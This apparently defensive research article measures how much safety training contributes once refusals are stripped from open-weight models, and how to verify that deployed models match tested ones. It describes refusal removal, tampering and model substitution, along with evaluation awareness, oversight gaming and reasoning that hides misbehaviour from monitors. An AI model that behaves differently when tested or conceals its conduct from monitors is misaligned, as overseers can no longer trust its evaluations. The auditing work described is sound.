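The knowledge test has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are related to weapons and attacks but harmless in themselves. The researchers take the option the model gives the highest probability, so they get an answer even when the model would have refused. This avoids the corrections that testers have to make when they don't have access to those probabilities. The compliance test has 1,111 open-ended dangerous requests, and another model grades whether each response complies. A third test, which doesn't enter the formula, measures the quality of answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

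Suppose a model gets 80% of the knowledge questions right and complies with 5% of the dangerous requests, and that removing its refusals raises compliance to 90%. Its effective dangerous capability rises from 0.04 (0.8 × 0.05) to 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), so the safety gap is 0.68.

The formula assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions. FAR.AI's researchers acknowledge that if the model is less accurate on dangerous requests, they have overestimated the danger. Guessing also inflates the estimate. A model that answered four-option questions at random would get about a quarter of them right, so it would score 0.25 if it complied with every request.

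### Llama and Qwen models of different sizes

The study covers Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. The researchers removed refusals by further training or by editing the models' weights directly. These are the biology results for Llama after further training, with the last three columns calculated from the published rates:

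| Parameters | Knowledge, original | Compliance, original | Compliance, stripped | Capability, original | Capability, stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

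The effective dangerous capability of the stripped models roughly doubles from the smallest to the largest. Tests of only the released versions would have missed almost all of this increase, since the smallest scores 0.01 and the largest 0.03. Knowledge accuracy hardly changes when the refusals are removed, so the safety training had reduced the models' willingness to help but not their knowledge.

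The gap is smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion because the released 70-billion model already complied with 18% of the requests. With safety training stripped from both, the larger model is more dangerous than the smaller one, but its safety training had prevented less harmful compliance.

Among the Qwen models, the gap grows mostly because the larger models refuse better. Between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the gap in biology widens from 0.41 to 0.60. Over that range, the stripped models' capability rises only from 0.74 to 0.77, while the released models' compliance falls from 43% to 21%. A growing gap can therefore mean that the underlying models are becoming more dangerous, that their safety training is improving, or both. Testers should publish both versions' scores along with the difference.

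The smallest Qwen model has a gap of −0.15. As released, it already complied with 74% of the dangerous requests, so there was little safety to remove. The further training damaged the model, reducing both its knowledge and its compliance.

### Checking the stripped model

A tester can catch this kind of damage by measuring general ability before and after the removal, but multiple-choice questions alone may not reveal it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama still got 73% of the biology questions right after further training, while the quality score for its trivia answers fell from 0.93 to 0.70. With the study's other removal method, the quality score was 0.92.

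In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared 21 open-weight models and checked that the modified versions kept most of their general ability. For each model and each kind of modification, they tried 40 configurations and chose the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test, by more than 10%. Without that limit, some modified models appeared more harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make their help useful. Even with the limit, all 21 models could be modified to score above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of harmful compliance.

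The 10% limit on how much a model's score can drop is less strict than it looks, because the scores come from only 560 of the test's questions. A model that scores 40% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and a 10% loss from that score is also 4 points. Using the same questions before and after makes the comparison more precise, but with 40 configurations to choose from, some damaged versions may have passed by luck.

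The tester also has to check that the refusals are gone. The 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 73% of the dangerous biology requests after further training, but with 98% after the other method. The measured safety gap for the same model is therefore 0.53 or 0.73, depending on how well the removal worked. The larger figure is the better estimate of what the safety training had been suppressing, especially as the model also wrote better answers after the second method.

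Searching for typical refusal phrases is a poor way to measure how often a model refuses. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that the refusal rates from this method agreed with a judge model's when averaged across the modified models, but the two differed by about 7 percentage points for a typical model. The judge may be wrong too, since nobody had compared its verdicts on modified models with human ones.

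A third control is to modify a copy of the model to the same extent for a harmless purpose. If the copy's safety scores stay the same, the tester can attribute the change in the stripped version to the targeted removal rather than to modification in general. In FAR.AI's version of this comparison, the scores changed. Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama on harmless answers, with the same settings and amount of training as for the stripped version, raised its compliance with dangerous biology requests from 3% to 60%. The stripped version reached 80%, so about three-quarters of the increase occurred without any harmful training data.

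The safety gap is still a valid measure despite this result, because it compares what users get with and without the refusals, however the refusals were lost. But the result shows that ordinary customisation can undo much of the safety training by accident. The control wasn't entirely neutral, because its training examples included harmful requests with harmless answers, many of them refusals. A better control would use only harmless requests. For models whose refusals were removed by editing, the equivalent control would be a random edit of the same size, which the study doesn't include.

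### Crediting separate ingredients of the training

The safety gap treats a developer's safety training as a single thing. To find out which parts of it last, a researcher needs models that differ only in those parts, and commercial developers rarely release any. The Safety Pretraining project did so for a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, and *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* used its checkpoints. All have the same size and architecture, but their training data differs:

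- unfiltered text
- only text that a classifier rated safe
- safe text plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones
- the same, plus tags that mark harmful material
- the same as the third, plus conversations in which the model refuses
- all of these ingredients together

The last four all start from filtered and rewritten text and form a two-by-two design for tags and refusals, so a researcher can measure what each adds with and without the other. The project added filtering and rewriting in only one order, so their separate contributions are less certain.

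The researchers sent 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to each model before and after trying to remove its refusals. The model trained with filtered and rewritten text, but no other safety measures, refused the most harmful prompts beforehand, but many of those refusals disappeared afterwards. Adding either tags or refusal conversations made the refusals more durable, and the model with all of these measures changed least. A developer who chose the model with the most refusals of harmful prompts before the removal attempt would therefore have picked one whose safety was easy to remove.

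The study concludes that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but none of the six checkpoints was trained on refusal conversations without the rewritten text, so the conclusion must be based on other evidence, such as the ordinary open models in the same study. The samples are also small. If a model refuses 40 of 50 harmful prompts, its true refusal rate could be from about 67% to 89%, so only large differences between checkpoints mean much.

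A failed removal also looks just like durable training. The study applied one procedure to every model, and Qwen3, an ordinary open model included for comparison, lost no refusals. Qwen3's training may be unusually robust, or the procedure may not have suited it. Hossain and colleagues' wider search found an effective modification for every model it covered, including models in the Qwen3 family. They also tested five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering, and the hardening failed in all five. The lasting refusals in the 1.7-billion-parameter model are therefore evidence that one kind of removal failed, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

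### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a much larger survey. The National reports that the group gave 134 models 627 requests that someone planning an attack might make. Each model received a safety score from 0 to 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on more severe subjects. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 with its refusals removed. All 13 models in the survey that had their refusals removed failed.

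FAR.AI tested the same Llama model and got a similar result. The model's compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 98% after the more successful attempt to remove its safety training. So almost all of this model's refusals came from training that someone with the weights can undo.

The 94-point fall doesn't show how much harm the stripped model could do. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism scores a model on whether it gives the requested answer, not on whether anyone could use that answer. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a much more capable one could fall by the same 94 points. The toolkit's formula would distinguish the two models because it multiplies compliance by knowledge.

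The released model's score also depends on how the tester words the requests. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* describes requests framed as coming from an openly declared terrorist, a covert operation or a safety researcher. Across the survey, the terrorist framing got a usable answer just under 2% of the time and the researcher framing 16.9% of the time. If a stripped model answered 97% of requests under either framing, safety training would appear to lower compliance by 95 percentage points in the first case and 80 in the second. A test that used only openly hostile requests would overstate what the training contributes.

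Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the stripped models, objects to treating them all as harmful. He told CBS News that refusals also block useful work, citing his company's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Advanced closed models refused to help because they misclassified the investigation as an attack, so the company used Chinese open-weight models. His objection also applies to the safety gap, because some of the help it counts as dangerous would go to defenders. Testing both versions on legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones would show how much of it would.

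### Newer models and added skills

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and safety training may have improved since. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases, with Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 among the newer models, and found that refusals had not become uniformly harder to remove. A developer therefore can't assume that a newer model will resist removal better and has to test each release.

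The worst-case test has to come before a model's release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies and there is little time to test afterward. ENTER.CO reports that copies of new open-weight models with their safeguards stripped out now appear online in under three days on average, compared with more than 24 days in 2024.

That test should also go further than removing refusals, because an attacker can train the model to be better at the harmful task. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). This version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of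 the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. These findings helped OpenAI decide to release the models.

Any improvement from extra training that adds skills is not part of the safety gap. If a stripped model scores 0.50 and the same model with added skills scores 0.65, safety training was not suppressing the additional 0.15. That increase matters for deciding whether to release the weights, but not for estimating what safety training contributes.

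### What the gap shows about hosted models

If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, the safety gap describes what a thief could gain from the weights, because ordinary customers can't edit them. But if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, harmless training could weaken its refusals, as it did in FAR.AI's study, so the developer has to test the customised versions too.

The published figures don't transfer to closed models such as Astra or Claude. FAR.AI's researchers point out that the Llama and Qwen models had limited safeguards, and developers of closed models may train their models quite differently. The gap also doesn't predict resistance to jailbreaks, because the compliance test used plainly worded dangerous requests.

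Open-weight models that are also available as hosted services allow a more direct comparison, provided that only one thing changes at a time. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the developer's hosted version of Kimi K3 with its filter on, and the published weights on another service without that filter. But the model reasoned before answering only in the first configuration, so any difference in results could come from the filter or from the reasoning. An outsider could separate the effects of training and filtering without the developer's help by starting from the same weights, keeping the settings fixed, and testing both the released model and a version with its safety training removed, each with and without the same filter.

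## Checking that the deployed product is the model that was tested

A safety result describes the model version, settings and prompt that the tester used. Customers may receive a different version, settings or prompt under the same name. If the difference affects how the model handles harmful requests, the tester's figure for what safety training contributes does not apply to the product.

### How the two can differ

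Outside testers often receive a model before its developer has finished it. SecureBio's capability results for Astra, for example, came from a pre-release checkpoint and a helpful-only one. Training after the test can strengthen or weaken the refusals the tester measured.

Whoever hosts the model may also compress it through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers, and a host can round them to 8 or 4 bits. A model with 70 billion weights then needs about 70 or 35 gigabytes of memory instead of 140, so it costs less to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, warn that such small changes might unintentionally affect a model's safety.

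Some services route requests among several models, perhaps sending some to a less busy variant when demand is high. If a service falls back to an older model, a different model also answers the request. Requests can also reach the wrong model by accident. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug report that the server in LM Studio, a program for running models, ignored the requested model name if only one model was running.

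The product can change even if the model's weights don't. A new system prompt can change the harmful-completion rate, as it did for Claude Opus 5, and new tools can give the model new ways to cause harm. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and by the end of the month had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Tests of Astra answering single questions reveal little about how it behaves when it runs continuously as an agent.

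New snapshots, compression and routing can change which weights produce the customer's responses, so they can change the safety training itself. A new prompt or tool leaves the training unchanged but changes the conditions in which it operates. A tester who finds a mismatch should establish which kind of change occurred, because the old measurement was made on a different model only if the weights changed.

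### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one involved a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ranked model was an "experimental chat version", but Meta published the weights of a different version. LMArena later added the published version, which ranked 32nd.

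Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena complained that the company should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Both versions were called Llama 4 Maverick, so someone who saw only the ranking would have expected the downloaded model to perform equally well.

A developer could do the same with a safety test by submitting a snapshot that refuses many requests and releasing one that refuses fewer. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and say similar problems might arise with safety results. LMArena could expose the difference between the tested and released versions of Maverick because Meta had published the weights. With a closed model, outsiders depend much more on what the developer discloses.

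### Checking the documents

STREAM is a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers how fully a developer reports a test, not whether the test was any good. Item 3(i) deals with model versions and has four parts:

- A: The developer says which tested versions were identical to the deployed model, or makes clear that none was.
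- B: If it tested other versions, it says which had the full set of deployed safeguards and which had fewer.
- C: If it didn't test the deployed version, it estimates how far the capability of at least one tested version differs from it.
- D: It labels the versions in each evaluation clearly and in agreement with A and B.

The estimate in part C can be rough. McCaslin and colleagues suggest running both versions on a benchmark that isn't saturated, or describing the main differences in their training. In their sample answer, a fictional company gives the date and time of each version it tested and confirms that one is identical to the public release.

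Applied to the biology results in Astra's system card, the four parts give a mixed picture.

| Part | What OpenAI discloses | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its own three tests for the "Critical" level cover the production model and a helpful-only version | SecureBio's "pre-release" label doesn't settle whether that checkpoint has the released weights |
| B | SecureBio ran its capability tests with the production classifiers off | How OpenAI made the helpful-only version |
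| C | On its own three tests, readers can compare the two versions directly | For six of SecureBio's tests, OpenAI gives a score from only one checkpoint, so the scores provide no estimate of the difference |
| D | Each of those six Astra scores has a checkpoint label | In the test of reproducing biology models, the score for GPT-5.6 Sol has no matching label |

OpenAI also warns in the card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the values it published at launch. Someone measuring progress from Sol to Astra may therefore be using a different version of Sol from the one in Sol's own card, so a model's name isn't enough to identify it.

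Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 falls short on part D in a different way. It doesn't identify which snapshot produced each of the highest biology scores, so a reader can't tell whether those scores came from the model on sale.

A document can only describe the versions its authors know about, and it may be out of date the day after publication. It also can't show whether another company hosting the same open-weight model has compressed or replaced that model. Finding that out requires testing the product itself.

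### The rank-based uniformity test

Suppose a tester has the weights of the evaluated model and can send prompts to the endpoint that customers use. Comparing the two sets of answers word for word won't show whether the endpoint runs the same model. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to local copies of the same models, with both set to always choose the most likely next word. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

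The tester therefore has to compare probability distributions. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, the endpoint's responses follow the same distribution as the reference model's under the same settings. The alternative is that the distributions differ for at least one prompt. Zhu and colleagues test the null hypothesis in five steps:

1. Send each of a set of ordinary prompts to the endpoint once.
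2. Run the reference model many times on each prompt. They ran it 100 times.
3. Give every response a numerical score.
4. For each prompt, find the percentile rank of the endpoint's score among the reference scores.
5. Test whether these ranks are spread uniformly between 0 and 1.

They chose the average log-rank as the score. At each point in a response, the reference model can rank all possible tokens (words or parts of words) from most to least likely. If a four-token response uses the tokens ranked 1st, 1st, 3rd and 2nd, its score is (ln 1 + ln 1 + ln 3 + ln 2)/4, or about 0.45. A higher score means the wording is less likely under the reference model.

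The percentile rank is

*r* = (*L* + *U* × *E*)/*m*

where *m* is the number of reference responses, *L* is how many of them score lower than the endpoint's response, *E* is how many score the same, and *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 81 of 100 reference responses score lower, 4 score the same and *U* is 0.5, the rank is 0.83.

If the endpoint runs the reference model, its response to a prompt comes from the same distribution as the reference responses, so it is equally likely to take any rank among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should be uniformly distributed. If they cluster, something about the endpoint differs from the reference model.

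The last step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which measures how far the sorted ranks are from even spacing:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest rank. These are invented results for two endpoints with five prompts each:

| Position | Even spacing | Endpoint A | Endpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
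| 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

For endpoint A, the squared differences add up to 0.016, and adding 1/60 gives a statistic of about 0.03. For endpoint B, they add up to 0.591, which gives about 0.61. With five prompts, an endpoint serving the reference model would produce a value that high only about 2% of the time, so the tester rejects the null hypothesis for B at the usual 5% level. All of B's ranks are above 0.6, so the reference model consistently assigns B's wording a lower probability than its own.

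Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't prove that the models are the same. Two different models could have similar log-rank scores, or the prompts might miss the subjects on which they differ. The second possibility matters a great deal for safety. If someone retrains a model so that it no longer refuses one kind of harmful request, and only one ordinary prompt in a hundred touches that subject, 99 of 100 ranks may look normal. The tester should therefore include prompts close to the ones in the safety test.

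### What the test can detect

Zhu and colleagues ran the test with 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. They varied the share of requests that a simulated provider passed to a different model, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. An average of about 0.05 is no better than the false-alarm rate.

| What the endpoint used instead | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
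| The same model compressed to 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| The same model compressed to 4 bits | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| The same model with a hidden jailbreaking system prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The results are fairly encouraging for safety, since the test detected a hidden prompt meant to defeat refusals from its effect on answers to ordinary questions. The test also detected further training after a single pass through 500 examples. It barely detected compression to 8 bits. The compression may have changed the model very little, but ordinary conversations can't rule out a shift in borderline refusals, so the tester should also repeat part of the safety test on the endpoint.

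A statistically significant difference between the deployed model and the reference model doesn't show that the provider is dishonest. When Zhu and colleagues tested commercial hosts of a small Llama model, they found significant differences at two of them in 96% and 99% of trials. The test alone can't show whether these came from compression, other software or a different model. Trivial differences can also set off some tests. Another method, which compares text character by character, flagged one Mistral endpoint every time because the service left out the space at the start of each response. With the space restored, it flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time.

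### Partial substitution

A provider can make detection much harder by substituting only some of the responses. Suppose it sends 10% of requests to another model, and the tester uses 100 prompts. Even if every substituted response ranked above all the reference responses, the other 90 or so ranks would still be uniform. The statistic would average about 0.51, just above the 0.46 or so needed to reject the null hypothesis, and the tester would catch the provider only about half the time. Real substitutes usually stand out less, so the tester would catch them even less often.

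In April 2025, Cai and colleagues tested several methods for detecting model substitution by providers trying to hide it. Text classifiers trained on 10,000 responses from each version of a model distinguished compressed models from the originals with only 49% to 52% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. When asked to identify itself, a model revealed at most its family and developer, and a system prompt could often make it claim to be a different model.

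Benchmark scores were not much help in detecting a substituted model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. If it did, a safety audit that used a public set of harmful requests would measure the refusals of a model that most customers never reach.

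Cai and colleagues also tested a statistical method called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a sample of responses from the endpoint with a reference sample. It measures how similar responses are within each sample and between the two, for example by counting the positions at which two responses have the same token. If responses are as similar between the samples as within them, the samples probably come from the same model. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the responses between the samples and recalculates the difference.

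They applied this to 70-billion-parameter Llama models, mixing responses from the original with responses from its compressed 8-bit version. The method could detect complete substitution, but when only 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit version, its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

### Honest differences in settings

Honest providers also serve the same model in different ways. They choose a temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. They may also exclude the least likely tokens, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt. They often don't document these choices. If a tester generates reference responses at a temperature of 0.5 and the endpoint uses 1.0, the endpoint's wording will look unusual even though the weights are identical.

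*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) therefore tests the broader null hypothesis that the endpoint's responses could have come from the claimed model under at least one legitimate configuration. The method relies on the fact that a changed setting tends to shift all the responses together, while partial substitution adds some responses that remain unusual at any temperature.

The tester first measures how surprising each response is to the claimed model. For a response and a trial temperature *T*, the score is

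*z*(*T*) = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ)/√(Σσₜ²)

where *s*ₜ is the surprise of the token that appeared at position *t* (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. A score of 3 means that the response is three standard deviations more surprising than a typical one.

The tester then finds the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. The tester counts the responses that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, they found the count that only 5% of honest audits would exceed, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold. For short responses from Qwen3.8-27B the threshold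 was 7 out of 200, so the tester would flag an endpoint with eight or more such responses.

They checked the method on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, and it wrongly flagged none of them in more than 6.9% of audits. They then simulated partial substitution by mixing responses from other models with genuine ones. These are some of the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests:

| Substitute | Responses | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
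|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

In 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and response type, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics chip. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the rank-based test to allow for the same range of legitimate settings, it became so insensitive that it never detected 10% substitution on short responses.

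The audit's result depends heavily on which settings the tester lists as legitimate. Qwen's own developer applies a penalty that discourages the model from repeating itself. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of the calibration, they wrongly flagged the developer's endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short responses. But each setting the tester adds to the list is another difference that the audit is designed not to flag.

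Mei and colleagues count a default system prompt as legitimate, which is reasonable for billing because the customer still gets the model they paid for. But the prompt may affect safety more than a small change in the weights would. The method has most trouble detecting Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. An older release may have noticeably weaker refusals, as GPT-5.6 Sol does compared with Astra, so it is one of the substitutes a safety tester would most want to catch. With short responses, the method flagged endpoints that compress models to 4 bits in at most 1.3% of audits. Passing this audit is good evidence against a cheap substitute from another family, but only weak evidence that refusals are unchanged.

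### Closed models

These tests need the weights of the claimed model, which outsiders don't have for Astra or Claude. Outsiders can still compare responses collected at different times. An evaluator with access before release can save many responses to ordinary prompts, then send the same prompts to the public product after launch. Maximum mean discrepancy suits this comparison because it needs only two samples of responses. If the difference is significant, something has changed, and the evaluator should ask the developer what. An evaluator with access only to the public product can use this method to detect later changes, but not a mismatch that was there from the start.

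Some services also return the probabilities of the tokens they generate. These probabilities are much more sensitive to changes in the weights than the text alone, although they vary somewhat with hardware and software. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position and Anthropic returned none. Providers can stop returning this information at any time.

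With the provider's cooperation, a trusted auditor could hide a signature in a model's reasoning summary, the short account of its reasoning that a hosted model may show alongside its answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. Before launch, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary for each model, with limited overlap between models. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries.

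After launch, the auditor needs only the summary, the claimed name and the key. Suppose summaries of 100 tokens from the genuine model contain 45 of its chosen tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with only 30 is three standard deviations too low, which suggests that another model wrote it. (These figures are invented.)

Zhang and colleagues tested this mainly on four small open models, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they detected substitution 99.9% of the time on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. Deleting words or reordering sentences made almost no difference. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced the average detection rate on mathematics to 79% and the lowest to 57%. When an attacker trained a substitute model to imitate the signed summaries, the auditor accepted up to 63%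 of the forgeries.

The method has two larger gaps when used to check safety training. It checks only which model wrote the summary, so a provider could have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. It also defines a model's identity as its family and size. An earlier snapshot with weaker refusals has the same family and size, so the method wouldn't treat swapping it in for the tested snapshot as a substitution.

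Hardware attestation can address both gaps. Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. The hardware can certify a digital fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there. If the evaluator recorded the fingerprint of the tested model, a customer or auditor can check that the endpoint is running exactly the same weights. Compressing the weights to 8 bits or training the model for one more round would change the fingerprint.

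Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With one request at a time, the protected version produced 99 tokens per second instead of 117, a loss of 15%. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial service runs, it produced 943 instead of 971, a loss of 3%. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

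The cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Providers have to agree to offer attestation, and outsiders need to be able to inspect the serving software and match each fingerprint to its model. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover a system prompt or filter that runs elsewhere, so the provider would have to include those in the certified software or disclose them separately. But attestation is the only one of these methods that could prove that the tested snapshot produced a particular answer.

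### Matching behaviour as well as identity

Even with identical weights, a model can behave differently in a test and in real use if it recognises the test, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Suppose two models each misbehave in 5% of the tasks they don't recognise as tests, and in none of the tasks they do. If the first recognises 40% of the tests and the second 10%, their measured rates will be 3% and 4.5%. The first will look a third safer, although both would misbehave in 5% of tasks in real use.

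A model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it. In Astra's system card, OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for cases in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to show. OpenAI can measure only the metagaming that the model writes in its reasoning, so it calls this measure "verbalized" metagaming.

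How often a model appears to notice that it is being tested also depends on the test. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. In OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work, the figure was 8.83%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but tasks taken from real work probably look less like tests than tasks written to provoke misbehaviour.

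This is the reasoning behind deployment simulation, in which a developer uses records of real use to predict how a new model will behave after launch. According to AI Brief (2026), OpenAI published a study of the method in June 2026, based on about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed. The median error was a factor of 1.5, meaning that half of the predictions were off by at least that much. If the method predicted 10 occurrences of a behaviour in 100,000 conversations, an error of that size would put the real figure at about 7 or 15. OpenAI also tried the method on 120,000 records of coding agents, simulating their tools so that nothing they did affected live systems.

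OpenAI tested Astra by simulating more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

Evaluation awareness could explain part of this improvement, since Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test more often than Sol's, which did so in 2.56% of tasks. But if both models behaved perfectly whenever they mentioned a test and were otherwise equally likely to misbehave, Astra would receive only about 6% fewer flags than Sol, rather than the observed 50%. For awareness to explain the whole difference, Astra would have to recognise about half of the tasks as tests and almost never mention it in its reasoning. That can't be ruled out, but the recorded reasoning supports only a much weaker claim.

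The flags also depend on what the monitor can see. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a monitor that relies on the reasoning could miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. But Forkast says that, according to the system card, Astra is easier than Sol to monitor from actions alone. The comparison would be more convincing if OpenAI also gave the number of flags based only on actions.

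The simulation covers coding work inside OpenAI, where few people are likely to ask for help with a crime. It therefore provides evidence about how Astra behaves on legitimate tasks, but very little about its refusals. It can also miss rare behaviour, since zero failures in 54,000 independent tasks would still be consistent with a failure rate of about one in 18,000. In September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to the card that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

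A developer can check a simulation by comparing its predicted rate of flags with the rate in real traffic. If the simulation predicts 20 flags per 100,000 tasks and the monitors record 60, the prediction is off by a factor of 3, twice the median error in OpenAI's study. The developer should first confirm that the product is running the tested weights, prompt and tools. If it is, customers may be giving the model different work, or the model may have recognised the simulation. To find out which, the developer can rerun the simulation with a new sample of tasks from real use. If the simulated rate rises to about 60, the work had changed. If it stays near 20, the model is probably behaving differently in the simulation.
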